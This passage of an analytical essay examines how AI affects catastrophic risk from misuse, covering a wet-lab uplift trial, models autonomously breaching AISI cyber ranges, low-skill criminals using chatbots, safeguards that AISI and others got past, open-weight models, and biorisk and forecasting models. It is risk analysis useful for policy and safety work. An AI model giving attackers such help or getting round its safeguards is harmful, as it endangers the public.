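| Grew cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Core tasks, as the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
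| Core tasks, as outside forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The percentages in the first row represent four people who succeeded with AI and five who succeeded without it. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore accurate, but it is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

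Other measures suggest AI helped a little. The AI group grew cells about six days sooner, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The mid-2025 models almost certainly gave far less than the elevenfold gain that Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had modelled for a future AI.

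Zhang's participants used models from the same period, so newer models can't explain why AI quadrupled accuracy on computer tasks but changed so little in the laboratory. One reason is that the internet already taught some of the skills well. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On a harder task that required analyzing genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong answers that beginners were poorly equipped to catch. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. AI users also lost confidence in it over the weeks, while people without it became surer that it would have helped them.

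More than half of the beginners in the internet-only group taught themselves to grow cells, a skill the researchers had expected to depend on a mentor, and five (6.6%) finished every core task without AI. Part of the tacit-knowledge barrier was evidently lower than many people thought, even before AI. But the 6.6% can't be taken as the share of undergraduates who could start an epidemic, because the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do each stage separately. An attacker would have to arrange everything, join up the stages and avoid attention.

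### Biology since the summer of 2025

The companies became less confident that their models were safe in this respect as the models improved. In December 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Two months later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with extra protections and said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

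When Google and Anthropic had experts try to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up research for people with expertise. They tended to confuse novices by agreeing too readily, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed still worried more about skilled people, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about untrained ones. If they were right, AI at that point was raising the chance of success (*s*) for people already in or near the able group more than the size of that group (*N*).

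Today's models are much more capable than any of these, so the laboratory trial provides little evidence of what a beginner could do with them. Researchers can't learn this from a test like SecureBio's, on which a model outscored the experts in early 2025. They would have to repeat the trial with current models and far more participants.

### Hacking

An AI model can hack without a person doing any physical work. A model that can plan an intrusion can also carry it out, so its user may need little more than an account, a target and some money.

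AISI tests this on simulated company networks that it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The network was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to hold out for much longer. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results for three OpenAI models:

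| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All 12 runs succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. Even that rate would be remarkable, because the network's builders had not deliberately left a way in. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

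AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public version would not give the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the model a head start and that the network had no security team watching it. One might have noticed the intrusion. The security company Irregular tested the slightly older GPT-6 Astra and found it little better than its predecessor at evading detection, scoring 52% against 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

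### Crimes by people with little skill

Outside the laboratory, some people have already used AI to commit computer crimes that they probably could not have committed without it. In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted an unemployed man with no computing background of using chatbots to create malicious software. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that someone who apparently could not write working ransomware without Claude was selling it for $400 to $1,200 a copy. These sales widened the group further, because the buyers did not need to write the software either. In February 2026 Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. The criminal generally moved on to easier targets after meeting stronger defences.

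For a time these looked like isolated cases. Software companies were fixing flaws at record rates in the summer of 2026, but as of September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It blamed widely available automated hacking software, cheap and capable open models, and illegal resellers of access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI warned that both criminals and groups working for states were using one of the hacking programs.

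AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in attackers, because existing attackers may have taken up a new tool, as with drones. The NCSC thinks attackers are using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses in ways a typical attacker already could, but faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it expects AI to raise the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals. That would mean more attempts per attacker (*r*), and perhaps a higher chance of success, rather than more attackers (*N*). The cases from Japan, Anthropic and Amazon show that some newcomers have joined, but I know of no count of them.

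### Why hacking is not yet mass killing

Computer attacks have caused great expense but very few known deaths. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, largely by working the equipment by hand. A ransomware attack in 2024 disrupted blood tests at London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later found that the resulting delay had contributed to a patient's death. To kill 10,000 people this way, attackers who had broken into a network would still have to keep vital services down over a wide area for long enough to cause that many deaths, while engineers tried to restore them.

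AI models are getting better at reaching industrial equipment. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an industrial control system, and Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026. AISI cautioned that the model had got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure did not prove it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A later version succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The simulation measures whether a model can gain control of the system, but it does not estimate how many people would die as a result.

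Ransomware gangs also have a motive to avoid causing a catastrophe, since they need victims who can still pay. AI has probably done much more to widen the group able to hack than the group able to cause a catastrophe by hacking.

### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

On 1 January 2025, an American special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, shooting himself just before the explosion. Seven people had minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. He also had years of military training, so he may not have needed the help.

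Federal investigators said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May 2025 had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They also accused another man of supplying him with materials. AI may have made the bomb more powerful or saved him time, but he apparently had other help too.

Later cases involved guns, which require no technical help. Court records show that the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had exchanged messages with ChatGPT beforehand. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content but decided that the case did not meet its standard for telling the police.

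None of these cases shows that a chatbot gave an attacker a capability they would otherwise have lacked. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some attackers will have used them, just as earlier attackers used search engines. The same caution applies to a study, mentioned by The Decoder, of terrorist groups that got commercial chatbots to help them plan attacks despite the safeguards. A chatbot could also affect intent, by encouraging someone or making an attack seem feasible, and a comparison of technical skill would not measure that.

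The Tumbler Ridge case also shows why it matters where a model runs. A company that runs its own model can notice a user's interest in violence, ban the user and alert the police, but nobody can do this when the model runs on the user's own computer.

### What counts as dangerous help

AI companies set thresholds at which a model needs stronger protections, and they define the biology thresholds largely by whom the model helps. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it meaningfully helps novices (people with a basic technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. It can reach the next level, "Critical", by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly distinguished between helping people with basic technical training and substantially helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

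The lower thresholds mainly concern the number of actors able to cause catastrophe (*N*), while the higher ones mainly concern how much harm capable people can do. A company that focused on the higher thresholds could miss a large increase in *N*, because a model can help many beginners make a known pathogen even if it adds nothing to an expert's knowledge.

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking depends little on the user's skill. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and AISI thinks its own results support the rating.

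The model went on the market despite its "Critical" rating. OpenAI also held back the earlier GPT-6 Astra only briefly, although it had been unable to rule out a "Critical" rating for it. OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access first and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. A head start of days gives defenders little time to repair anything, so nearly all the protection has to come from the safeguards on the public version.

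### Safeguards and open models

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, use separate filters to block such requests, monitor accounts and ban people who misuse the service. But in December 2025 AISI reported that it could still get past the safeguards of every model it had tested, according to MLex. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, though most of it would also have legitimate uses.

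Imperfect safeguards can still keep some people from becoming able to cause catastrophe. Righetti's estimates suggest that many would-be attackers give up when a project drags on, and an AI model's refusals slow a project down. Repeated attempts may also attract the AI company's attention. Safeguards might therefore stop the impulsive loner Amodei describes, even if a determined expert could get through.

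Open-weight models remove most of this protection, because the developer no longer controls who uses them or how. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two such models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. The open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas in 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A long run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

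If the gap between open and closed models stayed the same, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI warns against assuming the gap will hold, because its comparison did not show whether open models could repeat the big jumps closed models made from April 2026 onwards. The British and American institutes tested the open model Kimi K3 that summer and found that it also trailed the leading American closed models.

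AISI also says that its figures for hacking can't be applied to other abilities, so the gap in biology could be longer or shorter. Most specialised biological design tools, which predict how proteins behave or help design new ones, are already open and have no safeguards, according to Transformer. But using them takes expertise, so they mostly help people who are already close to being able to act. That would change if general-purpose AI agents learned to operate them for beginners, which Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects to happen within a few years.

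One possible protection for open models is to leave dangerous material out of their training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for protein models and did little damage to their other abilities, but that the protection might not last once other people modified them.

### Why one unguarded model matters so much

Someone looking for dangerous help needs only one model that will give it. If ten companies have equally capable models and nine of them block every dangerous request, the tenth can still supply almost everyone who wants help. The size of the group able to act therefore depends much more on the most capable model without effective safeguards than on the average standard of safety across the industry.

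The unilateralist's curse applies to model releases. Suppose that each of ten developers has a 10% chance of releasing an unguarded model at some dangerous level of ability. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Even a careful developer could honestly conclude that the benefits of release outweigh the risk, because open models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own needs and do safety research that closed models don't allow.

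The developer also couldn't undo the mistake. A company can withdraw a closed model or strengthen its safeguards when it discovers a danger, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The group able to act may still shrink if defences improve.

Restraint by the other nine companies would still give defenders more time, and how much that helps depends on what they can do with it. In software they can do a lot in a few months. The Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Organisations still have to install the fixes, and the NCSC's Dave Chismon expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Four to seven months would help much less against an engineered epidemic, because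 defenders cannot protect a population from an unknown disease by distributing a software fix.

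## What do published estimates say AI does to total risk?

To estimate how much AI adds to total risk, researchers have to combine how many people could cause a catastrophe, how many of them would try and how often they would succeed. Righetti did this for epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are started deliberately by a lone actor, which he defines to include groups of up to five. He leaves out terrorist organisations, states and weapons that do not spread from person to person, so his result is closer to a lower bound on biological risk from AI than to a total.

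### Righetti's model

Righetti built on earlier models, including one by Sandberg and Nelson, and multiplies six quantities:

people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths

Laboratory success means making a virus in a working laboratory where nobody interferes. Operational success means managing everything else a real attack requires. The product of the first three quantities is the size of the able group, *N* in the formula for total risk. The attempt rate is *r*, and the chance that an able person's attempt causes an epidemic is *s*. The formula has no term for the number of deaths because it counts catastrophes of any size equally.

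He runs the calculation for three groups: 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million graduates in science and engineering, and 200 million other people. He counts only people who could afford the work, and his laboratory success rates already account for those who would give up.

He then changes the inputs to represent a future AI that coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning. In this scenario, a trial would find that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus within three months, and a panel of judges would rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. There are no new safeguards. These are his central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets:

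| | Without such AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to act | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Over 20 years, those central estimates amount to a 3% chance of an epidemic without such AI and a 19% chance with it. The figure of 14,000 deaths a year is an average over many years with no deaths and a rare year with an epidemic, which Righetti expects to kill about 2.5 million people. He values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at roughly $100 billion, which meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

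The ranges for yearly risk and expected deaths are so wide that the top of each range without AI is higher than the central estimate with it. Most of this uncertainty comes from inputs that affect both columns, such as how many people want to start an epidemic. If Righetti has set those inputs too high or too low, both columns are wrong in the same direction, so the overlap doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

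### Why the able group grows faster than the risk

Righetti's summary table gives enough point values to work through the calculation by hand. The table labels the operational figures as the share of people who would be caught, but the calculation here follows the main text in treating them as the share who succeed.

| Group | Laboratory success | Operational success | Able now | Able with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
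| Biology doctorates | 20%, rising to 40% | 67% | 20,100 | 40,200 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 1%, rising to 11% | 33% | 66,000 | 726,000 |
| Everyone else | 0.1%, rising to 1% | 33% | 66,000 | 660,000 |
| Total | | | 152,100 | 1,426,200 |

The number of able people grows 9.4 times. The yearly risk is the number of able people in each group times that group's attempt rate (0.3 per million a year for the biologists, 0.03 for the graduates and 0.01 for everyone else), summed across the groups and multiplied by Righetti's 20% chance that an attempt causes an epidemic. If AI leaves the attempt rates unchanged, the risk grows from 0.17% a year to 0.81%, or 4.7 times.

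The risk grows more slowly because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Before AI, biologists make up 13% of the able group but account for 70% of the attempts. AI only doubles the number of able biologists but multiplies the number of able people in the other two groups by ten or eleven, so about 98% of the newcomers come from those two groups. On average, a newcomer is 44% as likely to try as someone who was already able.

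Righetti also assumes that people without biology doctorates become twice as likely to try once AI has improved their chances. With that assumption, the risk reaches 1.38% a year, 7.9 times its original level.

These results differ somewhat from Righetti's own, in which the able group grows 11-fold and the risk sevenfold. He drew each input at random from a range, repeated this 100,000 times and reported the median result. Because some of the ranges have long tails of high values, the median of the product is not the product of the medians. For example, multiplying his own figures of 0.15% and 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths, but the median he reports is 2,000.

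Medians also understate the number of deaths a government should expect on average. If Righetti's uncertainty about deaths is roughly symmetrical on a scale of powers of ten, the mean is about four times the median, with or without AI.

### How much depends on the attempt rates

The attempt rates are the least certain part of the model. This table keeps the able groups and the 20% chance of an epidemic the same, and changes only how often people try:

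| Attempt rate | Epidemic risk per year now | With AI | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's rates, unchanged by AI | 0.17% | 0.81% | 4.7 times |
| Righetti's rates, doubled by AI for non-biologists | 0.17% | 1.38% | 7.9 times |
| 0.001 per million for everyone | 0.003% | 0.029% | 9.4 times |
| 0.33 per million for everyone | 1.0% | 9.4% | 9.4 times |

The rate of 0.001 is a tenth of the lowest rate in Righetti's model, and 0.33 is the rate at which airline pilots deliberately crash their planes. The risk is 330 times higher at the pilots' rate, but AI multiplies it by 9.4 at both rates. As long as AI does not change the attempt rates, it multiplies the risk by at least two, if only biologists ever try, and at most 11, if only science and engineering graduates do. The limit of 11 holds even if Amodei is right that skilled people are the least inclined to attack.

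So the attempt rates largely determine whether the risk is one epidemic every few thousand years or one every ten years, but they have much less effect on how many times AI multiplies that risk. The growth in the number of people able to cause an epidemic, however, is an assumption. Righetti introduces it by raising the graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%, and mid-2025 models fell far short of that gain in Active Site's trial.

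Righetti's assumption that AI leaves operational success rates unchanged is also open to question. He expects AI's help with planning to make up for the newcomers being less capable than people who could have made a virus without AI. If AI helped in the laboratory but did little for planning, more of the newcomers would fail, and the able group would grow by less than 9.4 times.

If AI raises both ability and willingness, the effects multiply. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises, to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. A government that measured only AI's effect on laboratory skill could therefore badly underestimate the danger if people also became more willing to try.

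Righetti's second scenario adds an AI that helps find more dangerous viruses. The able group stays at 981,000 and the yearly risk rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000. Most of the increase comes from deadlier epidemics, which Righetti expects to kill 10 million people on average in this scenario.

### Guesses and reviewers

Righetti's 20% chance of an epidemic is roughly the product of three guesses. He assumes a 40% chance that some known virus could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose the right virus, and an 80% chance that it would then spread despite the response. He relies heavily on private conversations with experts for these guesses. He also withholds some details because they could help an attacker, which is a good reason, but it means outsiders can't check one of the most important numbers.

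Estimates of the number of deaths rest on better evidence, since historians have recorded many natural epidemics, but the average depends on a few enormous ones. In most of the estimates Righetti compared, the average epidemic kills between 1 million and 4.5 million people. If he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range falls to 0.4–1.1 million.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.1% without the AI to 0.6% with it, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 8,000. Righetti chose specialists who disagreed with one another, and in several cases two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. But all the reviewers had read his draft before they answered, which probably pulled their estimates towards his.

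The specialists' median answers also don't fit together very well. Their median for the yearly risk tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. If epidemics are equally deadly in both cases, expected deaths should triple too. Each specialist could still have been consistent, because the two medians were taken separately, but the mismatch is a reason not to take either increase too literally.

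### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, put similar questions to a larger group of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Righetti treated this survey's answers about attempt rates as an upper limit. The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, a threshold ten times Righetti's.

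In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median specialist put that chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

Taken at face value, the specialists' answers then implied a 2028 risk of 1.5% instead of 0.3%, but there are reasons to doubt that. The same specialists gave a slightly lower figure, 1.25%, if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. That should have produced the higher risk, because it would be a far bigger change than a high test score. The specialists may have thought that an AI able to match the virologists would be dangerous in many other ways. In the laboratory, o3 also turned out to be much less helpful to beginners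 than its score suggested.

In the survey's scenario where half of non-experts could make a virus, the median specialist thought that safeguards would bring the risk down from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to where it started. This would require AI companies to stop users from getting round their models' protections, the most advanced models to stay closed, and major economies to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen customers and orders.

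The AI measures in that package are further from being in place than the specialists' answer might suggest, because existing safeguards are imperfect and open models trail closed ones by only months. Keeping the most advanced models closed would delay access to dangerous help, but an open model could provide the same help later. Screening would work even then, because it doesn't depend on which model a customer has used.

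### Forecasts after the laboratory trial

The institute also surveyed 77 people about Active Site's trial before anyone knew the results. This time the risk question covered any outbreak that humans caused, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though o3 had by then matched the virologists. A quarter of participants put the chance at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter at 1% or higher.

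The virologists had overestimated the beginners most. Their median forecast was that 40% of those with AI would finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The superforecasters predicted 16%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked what people would think if a future trial found a large effect:

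| Beginners who finish the core tasks with AI | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The forecasters thus thought that making beginners five times as successful would little more than double the risk. The number of able people seems to matter less here than in Righetti's model, but that may be because the forecasters' question also included laboratory accidents, and presumably attacks by states and organisations. Better-equipped beginners would do little to change those risks.

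Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3% come from such sources and stay fixed, while the other 0.1 grows in proportion to the beginners' success rate. Multiplying that rate by five gives 0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%, which is the forecasters' figure. Multiplying it by ten gives 1.2%, close to their 1.3%. The medians of a varied group needn't follow any formula, and other splits might fit nearly as well, but the forecasters' answers are consistent with a risk from beginners that grows in proportion to the number able to act, plus a larger risk that stays fixed.

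They did not expect this growth to come quickly. They predicted that if someone repeated the trial with new models, 7% of the beginners with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts just after seeing a disappointing result, and AI had already exceeded most forecasters' expectations on written tests. Only a repeat of the trial could show whether they have now overcorrected.

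### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

Estimates for epidemics cover only one route to catastrophe. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about catastrophes of any kind that kill more than 10% of the world's population (roughly 800 million people) within five years, a threshold far above 10,000 deaths. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid case, the median for such a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

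These figures count against the saturation argument. They leave about 5% for all non-AI dangers, including nuclear war and natural pandemics. If those dangers had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, AI would still add about 95% as much to total risk as it would without them. In the rapid case, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. But the question covered AI systems acting on their own as well as people using them, so the answers don't show how much of the risk comes from more people being able to cause a catastrophe.

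The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in September the median forecast from four leading AI models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. The human experts had estimated 2%. The models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. For a catastrophe from any cause, the models' median was 8.5%, which again leaves plenty of room for a new danger to raise the total. The models were probably trained on many of the same published estimates that human forecasters use, so they are not a fully independent check.

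Estimates can depend more on what counts as a catastrophe than on who makes the forecast. A panel of 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophe by 2030, and above 20% without the safeguards already in place, according to InternetUA's *Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ* (2026). IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says the panel rated each risk anonymously over three rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's reasoning before revising their answers. But the organisers counted more than $100 billion in economic damage as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. The institute's experts also gave high figures when the threshold was low, including a 62% chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

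### How good are the forecasters?

Forecasts of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction are hard to judge when the question is vague. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar published a survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack within five years at 50%. Whether they were right depends on the size of attack they had in mind. Al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out a series of chemical attacks in 2007, but no CBRN attack in those five years came close to killing 10,000 people. Even if the forecast counts as a miss, one event that fails to happen is weak evidence against a probability of 50%.

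Rare events are hard to learn from even when the question is precise. The chance of getting through ten years without an epidemic is 98.5% if the yearly risk is 0.15%, and still 90% if the yearly risk is 1.05%. Ten years without an epidemic would do little to show whether Righetti's lower or higher figure was correct.

Forecasters can be tested on questions that resolve sooner. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the forecasters badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumes no change, although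 the group's median forecast did somewhat better than individuals did.

The tournament also gives little help in deciding whom to believe about catastrophe. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports that specialists in biological risk generally gave higher estimates than superforecasters, except for natural epidemics, where the two groups nearly agreed. People who did well on the short-term questions did not share any particular view of the long-term risks.

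Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI in biology. AI matched virologists on a test years earlier than they expected, but it helped beginners in the laboratory much less than they expected. Applying a single correction to every forecast, such as doubling the estimated effect of AI, would therefore have improved some of their forecasts and worsened others.

### Thorstad's doubts about biorisk

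Toby Ord estimates a one in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will permanently destroy humanity's prospects by 2100. He bases this partly on the spread of biotechnology. In an interview, he said the pool of people that might include someone who wants to kill everyone could become "thousands or millions of times larger".

Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, finds almost no argument behind Ord's number. Ord asks what will happen when the pool of people able to cause a pandemic grows to include a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad replies that "questions are not arguments". In his view, Ord concentrates on showing that some groups have the motive, but needs to show that biotechnology will give them the means. Thorstad also denies that Aum wanted to destroy humanity. He cites specialists who expect any biological attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than the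 usual scenarios assume, and notes that even the huge Soviet programme struggled to produce useful weapons.

He has found a gap in the argument from numbers. A technique can spread to a million people without making them all able to cause a catastrophe, because most will lack something else an attack requires. In his remark about the pool, Ord does not distinguish between people who have the technique and people who are able to cause a catastrophe.

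A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023. Nobody could have empirical evidence of that yet. The reply is fair, but the same argument could defend almost any estimate, high or low. The commenter also objected to Thorstad's remark that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would not produce an existential catastrophe, saying the right comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them much deadlier.

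Righetti's model partly supplies what Thorstad asked for, because it puts a number on each step from an interested person to an epidemic. Several of those numbers are guesses, but critics can now dispute them one at a time. However, the model concerns a much smaller disaster than the one Thorstad doubts. He mentions an American government report on dangerous virus research that contains no existential risks but models outbreaks with up to 80 million deaths. One can accept everything he writes about extinction and still expect epidemics that kill far more than 10,000 people.

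The model does not support Ord either. The epidemic Righetti expects would kill about one person in every 3,300 alive today. To show that an epidemic could end civilisation, Ord would need a separate argument that someone could make a disease hundreds or thousands of times deadlier.

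## When do a few powerful actors pose more risk than many weak ones?

Ord and Righetti both worry about a growing number of people, most of whom would probably fail if they tried to cause an epidemic. If an attack is hard enough, one strong actor can pose more risk than thousands of weak ones. A few governments also hold nuclear weapons, and a leader would not need unusual motives to use them.

### A model of weak and strong attackers

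In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether many people with few resources pose more biological risk than a few powerful actors. In their model, an attacker has to complete a series of steps, which *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes as running from a malicious, misguided or irresponsible intention to a release.

An actor's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for the weakest actors, rises steeply for those of middling power, and levels off near certainty for the strongest. Power is distributed among actors according to a power law, as the death tolls of terrorist attacks roughly are, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

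An attacker has to pass every step, so the chances multiply. For a 50% chance of success overall, an attacker needs a 71% chance at each step if there are two steps, and a 92% chance at each if there are eight. A long series of steps therefore stops nearly everyone who isn't near the top of the curve.

Suppose a strong actor gets through each step 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. There are 10,000 weak actors for every strong one, and each of them makes one attempt:

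| Steps | Expected successes, one strong actor | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.0001 |

With two steps, the 10,000 weak actors together succeed more than 120 times as often as the strong one. With eight, the strong actor succeeds about 4,300 times as often as all the weak actors together. Each extra step multiplies the strong actor's advantage by nine, so there would have to be nine times as many weak actors to offset it.

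Sandberg and Nelson also found that a biological attack or accident would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps required falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

But the most likely attacker isn't necessarily the most powerful one. Suppose the example also included 100 medium-sized groups, each with a 60% chance of success at every step. If an attack takes eight steps, these groups would average 1.7 successful attacks in total, about four times as many as the strong actor. Organisations like Aum Shinrikyo could therefore be more dangerous than either governments or loners, because they outnumber governments and are far more capable than loners.

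The example also assumes that every actor is equally likely to try. The strong actor's 4,300-fold lead would disappear if that actor were 4,300 times less likely to try than a weak one. A government might be that reluctant if it feared an epidemic among its own people.

### One step much harder than the rest

When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does the most to limit who can succeed. If each weak actor had a one-in-a-million chance of passing one step, the chance that any of 10,000 weak actors would succeed would be at most 1%, even if AI made every other step certain.

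Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that newly designed biological agents do involve such a step. Establishing how the agent would spread in the real world is, in his view, tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. Spread depends mostly on the surroundings, including how people behave, so nobody can work it out from the agent's biology alone. He doesn't expect AI to change this, because the obstacle is a lack of data about the world.

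In his view, only a well-resourced organisation that wanted to do harm could get past this step, which rules out loners and well-meaning scientists who make a mistake. He thinks states mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to fight a war, which leaves ideological groups such as Aum. He would therefore put less effort into controlling access to tools such as synthetic DNA and more into intelligence work to find the large programme such a weapon would require.

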